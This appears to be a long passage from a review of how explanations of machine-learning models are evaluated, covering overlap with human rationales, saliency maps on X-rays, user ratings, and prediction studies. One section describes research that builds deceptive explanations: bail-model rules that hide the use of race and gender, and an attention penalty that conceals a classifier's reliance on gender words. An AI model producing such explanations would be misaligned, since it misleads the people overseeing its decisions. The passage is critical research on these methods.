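DeYoung and colleagues also compared methods that give every word a score. On five of the seven collections, attention weights ranked the human-marked words higher than LIME did. On a set of commonsense questions, even a random ordering of the words matched the human marks slightly better than LIME's did. But on all seven collections, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than deleting those with the highest attention weights.

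### What people leave out

People tend to mark enough text to justify an answer, which may not be all the text that supports it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected fuller marks for some of their test texts. Annotators also differ in what they mark. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average token F1 between one annotator and the majority of three was 0.62, even though each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. For film reviews it was 0.80. An explanation that scores 0.6 on the Wikipedia questions may agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

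Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, asked whether models find the marked words sufficient too. They took six collections, deleted every unmarked word, and measured how far each model's confidence in its original label fell. The language model RoBERTa was the most accurate model they tested, yet on five of the six collections it lost more confidence than simpler models did. Their examples show several things going wrong:

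- To check a claim about when the album *No Way Out* came out, an annotator left the album's title unmarked. Without it, the model's confidence collapsed.
- A comment on Wikipedia contained two personal attacks and the annotator marked one. Deleting the marked attack hardly changed the output, because the other was still there.
- An annotator marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences. That is enough for a person, but the model had not learned to rely on it.

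The first two are failures of the marks, and the third is a failure of the model. Marking words also cannot justify an answer that depends on something being absent, such as "no attack". Annotators marked under 5% of the words in comments without an attack, compared with 35% in comments with one, and it is unclear what a correct explanation of "no attack" should overlap with.

Some of the lost confidence may arise because the model was trained only on full texts, so a few isolated words are unfamiliar input. When Carton and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the marked words alone, its accuracy on such input improved in four of the six datasets. In three of those four, it was more accurate than an ordinary RoBERTa given the full text. The words people mark can therefore be good evidence for the correct answer even when they poorly reflect what a particular model uses.

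Carton and colleagues also deleted marked words at random. In the three collections where the model classifies a single text, its confidence fell slowly as words were removed, and they conclude that many of the marked words repeat the same evidence. If so, several different selections would justify the label equally well, and an explanation that gives only one of them scores lower for omitting the others. They advise against simply treating human rationales as a gold standard.

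### Radiologists' outlines as an alarm

The case for judging explanations by their overlap with human annotations is strongest in medicine. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods, across several network designs, with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. All seven were significantly worse than human experts at locating the disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but it fell furthest short of the experts on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. Its maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the network or the saliency method causes a poor match.

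If a heat map misses the lesion on an X-ray, either the network relied on something else, and its diagnosis is suspect, or the map is wrong, and the doctor should not rely on it. A doctor reading one X-ray may not need to know which, because both are reasons to stop and check. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes this use of heat maps, which could show doctors that a model is focusing on irrelevant spots. An engineer who has to repair the system does need to know whether the network or the map failed.

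Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, explained a network that classified brain scans as showing one of three kinds of tumour or none, with 97.9% accuracy. Pituitary tumours covered only 1.4% of the image on average, slightly less than one cell of the 8-by-8 grid from which Grad-CAM builds its map. The brightest point of that map fell inside the tumour 1.3% of the time. The paper's own method raised this to 7.3% on the same grid and 27.7% when it added a finer one. The network was the same throughout, so much of the mismatch between the maps and the tumours came from the coarseness of the maps.

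For the other two tumours, the new method's brightest point fell inside 23.6% of gliomas and 75.1% of meningiomas. Coarseness cannot explain this difference, because the tumours were of similar size, and the network recognised them equally well. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may use the swelling around a glioma, which lies outside the outline. They infer this from how the tumours grow, and the overlap scores cannot confirm it. If they are right, an accurate map would be treated as a warning sign even though the network had a medically sensible reason.

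A map can also fall on the lesion when something is wrong. LayerCAM scored 30.7% in the pointing game on these scans, the best of the eight existing methods, although its maps changed little when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones. A map that barely depends on the classifier's weights is unlikely to reveal a problem with what the classifier has learned. A map on the lesion is therefore much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than a map off the lesion is that something needs checking.

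### When overlap grades the explanation

Overlap is a fairer test of an explanation when other evidence shows that the network uses the marked region, as it presumably did in the study of breast X-rays by Lago and colleagues. Engineers could test this by blanking out the lesion and, for comparison, other areas of the same size. Even then, the outline has to contain everything the network uses. The pointing game also counts any point inside the outline equally as a hit.

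*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) also combines overlap with other evidence, pairing the pointing game with a test of whether the map identifies the regions that matter to the classifier. If a map does well on that test but badly at the pointing game, the classifier may have learned an effective method that people would not expect. The snow map would show this pattern, and the dog detector's map would show the reverse.

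Newer work still relies on overlap with human annotations. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark of visual explanations, describes the aim of a saliency method as highlighting the regions that influence a prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". These aims conflict if a classifier relies on snow. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues are more careful, calling human annotations a proxy and noting that a faithful map can score badly if a classifier uses the surroundings. They also add tests that remove parts of the image or randomise the network's weights. But they chose their method's settings by its overlap scores, which favours maps that fall on the marked region.

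Their results on everyday photographs also depend on the overlap score used. The new method ranked first of ten in the pointing game (94.7%) but eighth on IoU (26.1%). Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the highest IoU (42.8%) and scored 88.2% in the pointing game. The marked boxes covered 44% of the average photograph, so a diffuse map could fill more of the box than a concentrated one. On objects that covered less than a tenth of the photograph, the new method also had the highest IoU.

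## Ratings of explanations, and how persuasion enters them

Researchers can show people an explanation and ask what they think of it, instead of comparing it with marks that people made in advance. They usually use a questionnaire in which participants rate their agreement with statements about satisfaction, clarity or trust, often from 1 to 5.

### What the questionnaires ask

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a questionnaire for satisfaction, defined as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" a system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still uses a version with eight statements. One is "The explanations of how the trained model works are satisfactory to me," and another is that the explanations let the participant judge when to trust the model.

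Agreement with these statements shows how participants feel. Someone can sincerely agree that they understand a model after reading a false account of it. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to real understanding, but recommend testing users' understanding separately.

They also checked whether good explanations scored higher than bad ones on the questionnaire. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as false statements, so we can't tell whether the false statements lowered the ratings. None of the explanations was detailed and clear but false.

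*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites criticism that answers to trust questionnaires are unreliable and biased, and that people misread the response scales. It therefore measured whether participants relied on the system. Reliance is better evidence of trust, but a false explanation can also lead people to rely on a system.

### Explanations with no content

In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only a few pages, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the researcher should go first.

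*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a request for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw detailed ones, such as a description of how the algorithm used this information to calculate calorie needs.

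| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Felt they had understood how the app processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad that the app recommended | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were too small for firm conclusions, as Eiband and colleagues acknowledge. The empty explanations also promised the best result to anyone who followed the recommendation, and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result. The promise may have persuaded them, not just the presence of an explanation. The detailed explanations, which the study calls "real", were not true either, because the app had no working algorithm and showed recommendations the researchers had prepared. The third group therefore trusted a description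 of calculations that never took place.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 189 people in three equal groups, which received useful explanations, empty explanations or none. Participants practised choosing the best age for fictional people to start claiming a US Social Security pension, then took a test without help. For someone who should wait until 70, the useful explanation was that people with long lifespans should file later to get larger monthly payments. The empty one was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". On the test, participants were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none.

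The two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI assistant, so satisfaction did not show which explanations had taught people something. However, two of the three statements in this rating were about enjoying the assistant, and only one was about its explanations. Participants' ratings of how much the explanations had helped were inconclusive. Shymanski and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues, who argue that subjective ratings poorly predict how well people perform with an AI's help.

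Empty or false explanations do not always persuade. Participants in Shymanski and colleagues' experiment were no more satisfied with the practice session after empty explanations than after none. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with plausible but unfaithful explanations.

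### PASTA, a score that predicts people's ratings

Researchers need new participants to rate each new explanation method. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. Their PASTA combines a large collection of human ratings with a human-aligned score, which is trained to reproduce such ratings automatically.

Kazmierczak and colleagues applied 20 explanation methods to several image classifiers, using 1,000 pictures. Most methods produced saliency maps, and the rest listed named concepts, such as "wheel" or "muzzle", that counted towards the label. Trained annotators in India answered six questions about the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Five annotators rated each explanation, giving 633,000 ratings from only 24 people.

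The first question was "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?", which is directly about plausibility. The second was whether the annotator could trust the explanation. Two more were about how easy the explanation was to understand, for the annotator and for people of other backgrounds. The last two were about how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the picture.

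Annotators gave almost the same answers to the first two questions. For nearly every combination of method and classifier, the two average ratings differed by at most 0.02 points. Either people trusted explanations that resembled their own, or they answered both questions from one general impression. Either way, the question about trust adds little information.

Fifteen annotators also described in words, or marked with boxes, what they would have used to identify the object. They slightly preferred lists of concepts that resembled their own descriptions, but their ratings of saliency maps did not clearly correlate with how much of the bright area fell inside their boxes. These results are weaker support for the idea that people judge an explanation by how well it matches their own reasons.

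To train the score, Kazmierczak and colleagues laid each saliency map over its picture and used a large pretrained model to turn the result into a list of numbers. They wrote out the concepts as text and converted them in the same way. A small network then learned to predict the most common of the five ratings from these numbers and the classifier's label. Training minimised

L_s + 0.001 · L_mse + 0.01 · L_r

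where L_s is smaller the closer the predicted ratings are to being proportional to the real ones, L_mse is the average squared error, and L_r penalises the network for putting two explanations in the wrong order. No picture or explanation method appeared in both the training and the test data.

For the first question, the best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common rating, compared with 0.84 for a single annotator, although that annotator's own vote helped decide the most common rating. For ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.72. The score is therefore only a rough substitute for asking people, even if approval is all that matters.

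The score also cannot show whether an explanation is correct, because it depends only on the picture, the explanation and the label, not on how the classifier produced the label. Suppose two classifiers both label the husky "wolf", the first because of the snow and the second because of the animal's face. A map highlighting the face would get the same score for both, although it would be correct for only the second.

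### Ratings and faithfulness in PASTA

Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the ratings with a measure of faithfulness, based on how much a classifier's output changes when a program alters the marked or unmarked parts of a picture in one of four ways. The rank correlations between this measure and answers to the first question ranged from −0.05 to 0.08, so people's approval of an explanation barely predicted its faithfulness score.

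The faithfulness measure may be partly responsible. With one kind of alteration, every method averaged about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two of the classifiers. We can't learn much about whether people prefer the more faithful methods from a measure that barely separates them.

Kazmierczak and colleagues defend the ratings by arguing that human evaluations and computed metrics "measure complementary aspects" of explanations. People can judge whether an explanation is useful to them, but not whether it is faithful. This is a good reason to collect both, as long as nobody treats approval of an explanation as evidence that it is faithful. They make that mistake once, when they describe answers to the first two questions as ratings of "faithfulness to the model".

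### Optimising a map for approval

They also used the score to choose and produce explanations. In one experiment, they applied many methods to the same classifier and kept the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each picture. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the candidates. Choosing by predicted rating did not measurably reduce faithfulness here, but none of the methods had been designed to raise that rating.

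In another experiment, they changed the method itself. They used RISE, which tries many random masks over a picture and rates each mask by the score that the classifier gives the label. They replaced this rating with

w = λ · S_PASTA + (1 − λ) · S_proba

where S_PASTA is the predicted human rating, S_proba is the classifier's score for the label, and λ sets how much approval counts. When λ is 0, this is ordinary RISE. When λ is 1, only approval matters.

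With both terms in use, some maps located the object slightly more precisely. With λ at 1, the maps began to "hallucinate zones of interest" and left out other areas. The paper gives examples but no count of how often this happened. Such a map can't be relied on, because at λ = 1 the classifier's score drops out of the formula and the classifier affects the map only through the label it gave. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that this setting neglects the model's true behaviour.

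An invented example shows how a smaller λ can also change the explanation. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. For the husky photograph, a mask that leaves the snow visible gets 0.9 from the classifier and 0.3 for approval. A mask that leaves the face visible gets 0.2 and 0.8. The snow mask has the higher combined rating as long as

0.9 − 0.6λ > 0.2 + 0.6λ

which is true when λ is below about 0.58. Above that value the face wins, although the classifier still relies on the snow. Someone who sees only the finished map cannot tell that this has happened.

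### Explanations designed to hide a model's reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, designed explanations to win approval. They first asked 47 law students which information a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but not the two features the students wanted.

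The classifier was a set of readable rules, not a neural network, so the researchers could show some participants exactly how it worked. They also wrote three other sets of rules as explanations. Each gave the same output as the classifier in 97% to 99% of test cases, but the explanations mentioned different features. In the main experiment, 41of the students each saw either the real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

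| What participants saw | Mentioned race and gender | Mentioned jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with neither pair of features | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with only the features students wanted | No | Yes | 88% |

Trust was nearly ten times as high with the last explanation as with the real rules. The exact ratio is unreliable, because each group had only about ten people and 9.1% probably represents one person. But the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it appeared even though participants had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

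The students' judgement was reasonable given what they saw. They rejected a model that appeared to use race and gender, and mostly accepted one that did not appear to. They were misled because the explanation was wrong about what the model based its decisions on.

An explanation can match a model's outputs very closely and still name the wrong features. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. A model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0. An explanation that outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0 always matches it, even though the model never uses x₁. In real data, other information about a person can similarly stand in for race.

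Another six participants could ask for different explanations of the same classifier, including ones that separated defendants by race or gender. Only one of them trusted the classifier. This suggests letting people question a model helps, though six is a very small sample.

### Manipulated attention weights

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, hid the reasons of a neural network. Their classifier read short biographies and labelled each person a physician or a surgeon. They had selected the training data so that gender was a useful clue. To keep attention away from words such as "she" and "Mr", they added a penalty to training:

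−λ · log(1 − Σ_t α_t m_t)

where α_t is the attention weight on word t, m_t is 1 for a gender word and 0 for any other word, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if gender words get no attention and grows as they get more.

In an LSTM classifier, this reduced the share of attention on gender words from 50.3% to less than 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Without access to gender words, the same kind of classifier reached only 93.3% accuracy. The manipulated classifier was therefore almost certainly still using those words, which it could do because an LSTM carries information from word to word.

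Three graduate students then looked at 50 examples from each version of the classifier, with words highlighted according to the attention weights. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the original classifier's outputs and none of the manipulated one's. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the outputs. The average was 3.00 for the original and 2.67 for the manipulated version. Each student rated each version once, so the total scores differed by one point.

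A third classifier, trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method for producing very different attention weights, got the lowest possible average rating, 1.00. Its attention usually fell on one uninformative word. The students could therefore recognise a nonsensical explanation, but they could not tell when a sensible-looking one hid the use of gender.

Three people are too few to estimate how often such explanations would deceive others. Nobody knows which individual outputs depended on gender, so 66% is not the share the students got right. But the difference in accuracy makes it very unlikely that none of the manipulated classifier's outputs depended on gender.

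Both experiments involved deliberate deception. A developer who tries several honest methods and keeps the one with the best ratings also selects for persuasiveness, though more weakly and without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Newer studies and language models as raters

Recent studies have tested persuasive text written by language models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people an AI's answers to exam problems that were too hard for most of them, with 25 participants in each condition. Their figures imply that explanations arguing for the answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, with acceptance rising from 61% to 75% for correct answers and from 53% to 58% for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative, which is a little harsh, since acceptance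 rose more for correct answers.

They also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw answers one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses and did not always place more trust in the objectively better one.

Other researchers have tried to replace human raters with language models. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) compared these models with 38 people, mostly researchers and students. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested 14 models on five earlier user studies to see whether they ranked explanations in the same order as the participants. *XAI-Arena* (2026) tests language models as judges of explanations because human-centred evaluation is hard to repeat at scale.

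*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared how 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations of recommendations. Some models agreed moderately well with people on both the ratings and the ranking of the explanations. The models agreed poorly with each other in their ratings, and people agreed with each other even less. The paper warns that people and models may both find false information hard to spot.

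Language models could help researchers decide which explanations are worth showing to people. But these studies evaluate a model by how closely its ratings match human ratings, so a model that matched them perfectly would also rate highly the false explanations that people rate highly. Models' ratings also agree with each other more than people's do, but that doesn't make them correct.

### What ratings can establish

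Ratings are good evidence of whether people can understand an explanation. PASTA's annotators generally found saliency maps easier to understand than lists of concepts. PASTA's automatic score fell for some methods when Kazmierczak and colleagues applied them to larger classifiers, apparently because stray bright patches appeared in the background. A developer can infer from the lower score that readers may dislike these maps, but not whether the patches reflect something the classifier does.

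If an explanation is known to be correct, ratings can also show whether people accept the model's reasons. Most of the law students who saw the bail classifier's real rules rejected the classifier, which is useful to know before a court starts using it.

Ratings can also help explain why people reject a model that works well. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of its real accuracy. A hospital might therefore abandon an accurate model because its maps look strange, even if the maps are correct.

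Asking people for their reasons gives more detail, including reasons that a test of faithfulness could not reveal. In the nutrition study, five of the ten people who saw detailed explanations rejected the salad because its advantage over the other meals seemed too small to override their mother's tastes. Three of those who saw empty explanations said they had too little information to override those tastes.

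None of these uses requires a rating to measure correctness, and researchers can report the two separately. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) does so for networks trained to produce smoother maps. The study's 65 participants found the smoothed maps more sufficient and trustworthy, and a separate automatic test measured faithfulness. On one collection of photographs, the smoothed network was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 96.3% for an ordinarily trained one. People's trust in a map is therefore also a poor guide to how far they should trust the network.

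Eiband and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation in user studies, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. For saliency maps, researchers could include a map from a different network that is known to use other features. If people rate an animal detector's map at least as highly as the snow detector's own map, their ratings do not show which map explains the snow detector.

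## Whether explanations help people predict a model and catch its errors

Asking people to predict a model's output is the strongest form of human-grounded evaluation because predictions, unlike opinions of an explanation, can be marked right or wrong. Researchers can ask someone what a model will output for a new photograph of an animal, then run the model and check. Participants get no credit for liking the explanation, or for recognising the animal if the model mislabels it.

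### Scoring people against the model's outputs

Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs. To find out how much the explanation contributed, researchers subtract the accuracy that people reach without it:

gain = P(guess = f(x), with explanation) − P(guess = f(x), without explanation)

where f(x) is the model's output for input x, right or wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, kept two scores for this reason. One counted how often participants picked the species that the classifier had chosen, and the other how often they picked the true species.

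How much explanations appear to help depends heavily on the test inputs. Suppose the husky classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly. Someone who knows dogs but has seen no explanations can assume the classifier is always right, and will predict 90 of its outputs correctly. Someone who has learned from saliency maps that it relies on snow might predict 95, a gain of only 5 points, although this person understands the classifier far better. If the classifier is instead right on half of the test photographs, the first person's score falls to 50% and the second person still gets about 95%, a gain of 45 points. Careful researchers therefore test people on inputs that the classifier gets right half the time, so that knowing the right answer doesn't help them predict its output.

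### When an explanation gives away the output

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, people can see the explanation while they predict the model's output. Many explanation methods make this too easy because of leakage, where an explanation reveals the output without revealing the reason for it. For example, Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, which nearly always reveals the label.

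In an extreme case, an explanation method might put a bright dot in the left corner of the picture when the model's output is "wolf" and in the right corner when it is "husky". People who worked out the code could predict every output without learning that the model relies on snow. On a balanced test, their accuracy would be 50 percentage points higher than guessing.

Researchers can guard against this by testing people on new inputs. In one kind of test, people study explained examples, then predict the outputs for other inputs without explanations. The dot no longer helps them, so their accuracy falls back to 50%. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the input. If half of the alterations change the output, knowing the original output doesn't help people predict the new one.

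Explanations can still leak more general information, such as what the labels mean. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of people to predict the outputs of text classifiers. In some tests they replaced the label names with codes such as "Class_0", so that the language model had to rely on the examples and explanations. They then added a sham explanation that only gave the name behind each code, for example "surgeon". It scored higher than every genuine method of the same type, because a language model given the names can classify the texts itself.

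With the real label names visible, the language models often matched more than 70% of a classifier's outputs without seeing any examples or explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so in these cases the language models reproduced at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations barely changed their predictions. Poché and colleagues conclude that the score mostly reflects how well the language model can do the task, but they do not conclude that the explanations went unused.

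Sun also replaces people with a trained model and calculates the gain in the same way. That model receives explanations for the test inputs too, so leakage could raise its score. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs its prediction tests with both people and language models, so readers can at least compare the two.

### Where explanations helped people predict

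Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME.
- Anchor, which gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the label very likely.
- Prototypes, which show the most similar example that the network has stored.
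- A series of small edits that ends by changing the label.
- A combination of all four.

Only two results were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the personal records by 11 percentage points, give or take 9, from an average of 71% without explanations. Prototypes raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6, from an average of 63%. No method clearly helped with film reviews.

Even these two gains are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 would look significant by chance. Participants also answered the same questions twice, always without explanations first, so practice may have helped, though not by much, since most groups barely improved. The margins of error are wide enough that the study could have missed a useful effect. For example, the combined explanations raised accuracy on film reviews by 3.8 points,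 give or take 11.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided the practice problem by assigning each of its 1,150 participants to only one condition. Participants saw five photographs with a classifier's outputs and saliency maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new photographs without maps. They did this three times and could look back at the examples while answering.

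In the first of three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard image classifier labelled kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused. Some participants saw no maps, and others saw a map of whatever stands out in the photograph, made without using the classifier. The table gives the average percentage of outputs that participants predicted correctly over the three rounds, for three of the six methods tested. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of a photograph.

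| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient map | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The husky result is good evidence for Grad-CAM. Participants who had seen its maps scored 21 points higher than those who had seen none, and 24 points higher than those whose maps did not depend on the classifier. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so participants could not have reached these scores by knowing the animals. They must have learned something about this particular classifier from the maps.

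The results on leaves are harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge in this task, because few people know botany. But a map that highlights the right veins could teach someone to tell the two families apart. If the classifier is usually right, that person will predict its answers better, even if it relies on some other part of the leaf. The explanation would then have taught people how to classify the leaves, but not necessarily how the classifier does it.

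No map clearly helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed people where to look, such as at the ears, but not which property of the ears the classifier used. They support this with the finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. However, there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could have produced the same pattern.

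They also concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because people with the uninformative maps did worse than people with no maps. The evidence for this is weak, since the uninformative maps lowered accuracy by 3 points on the huskies but raised it by 1.5 on the leaves.

### Trust and prediction come apart

Explanations that people rate highly do not reliably help them predict a model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal's participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions. For film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to accuracy.

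In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, people's performance and mathematical scores. Each of 166 graduates in information technology saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that tends to trace edges. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with maps, estimated how often the classifier recognised that object, then judged whether it would label six more photographs correctly.

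| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error when estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on how many of seven mathematical scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM helped most with estimating the classifier's accuracy. On single photographs it beat LIME, but its lead over Guided Backpropagation could be due to chance. Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores overall, and Kares and colleagues tentatively recommend it where faithfulness is essential. That recommendation goes too far, because Guided Backpropagation was best on two of the three scores meant to measure faithfulness but worst on the third.

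Grad-CAM's advantage may also come from its presentation. Its maps appeared over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's appeared over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation's had no photograph behind them. However, all participants could see the original photograph just above the map.

No group worked without maps, so the study can't show whether any of the methods helped. The classifier, ResNet-50, labels roughly three-quarters of the photographs in its usual test set correctly. If the study's photographs were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, which is lower than the 37% error rate in the study.

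### When people make the decision themselves

People rarely use a model just to predict what it will do. A doctor, for example, wants the right diagnosis and has to decide when to accept the model's advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to decisions like this.

Both online experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. In the prediction task, 183 people knew the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Most saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, while smaller groups saw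 only the recommendation or had no AI.

Preferences reversed between the tasks, so a researcher who ran only the prediction task would have picked the explanation that most people in the decision task liked less. In the prediction task, 62% of people preferred the AI that showed similar meals, and 58% trusted it more. In the decision task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more.

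The decision-makers also did no better with the kind of explanation they preferred. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both kinds. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals, but only 48% of the time with ingredients, which they trusted more. A mismatched example is easy to notice, so if the AI has mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the pictures of fries make the error visible.

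Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but they can make a decision by simply accepting its advice. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking may have forced them to pay attention, so the result fits the mental-effort account, though the sample is small.

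The AI was simulated. The researchers chose both its recommendations and its explanations, so there was no computation for the explanations to describe faithfully. The experiment therefore shows which explanations lead people to check advice, but not which explanations are correct.

People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those without an AI. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so the explanations raised people's average accuracy to about the AI's level but not above it.

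### Catching a real classifier's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a real classifier, ResNet-34. They showed 320 lay people photographs with the classifier's label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was right. About two-thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of these errors occurred because the researchers had altered the photographs to cause them. Some participants also saw a saliency map. Others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label, with similarity calculated from the classifier's internal numbers.

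| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, Grad-CAM helped people no more than a map of the most prominent object that another network drew without using the classifier. Showing people similar photographs helped more. For example, if the classifier mislabels a bird as "lorikeet", three pictures of lorikeets let people see the mistake.

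On dog breeds, the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy, because few people can tell a Gordon setter from a similar breed. Rejecting every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was, though participants did not know how many labels were wrong. The harm also depends on the mix of photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match the original collection, people who were shown similar photographs were right 82.9% of the time on dog breeds, slightly more often than a program that accepted every label above a certain confidence (81.1%).

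In the same study, a map's overlap with boxes drawn around the object was at best a weak predictor of how well people did. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs and negligible elsewhere. A map that covers the object therefore isn't much more likely to help someone spot a wrong label than one that doesn't.

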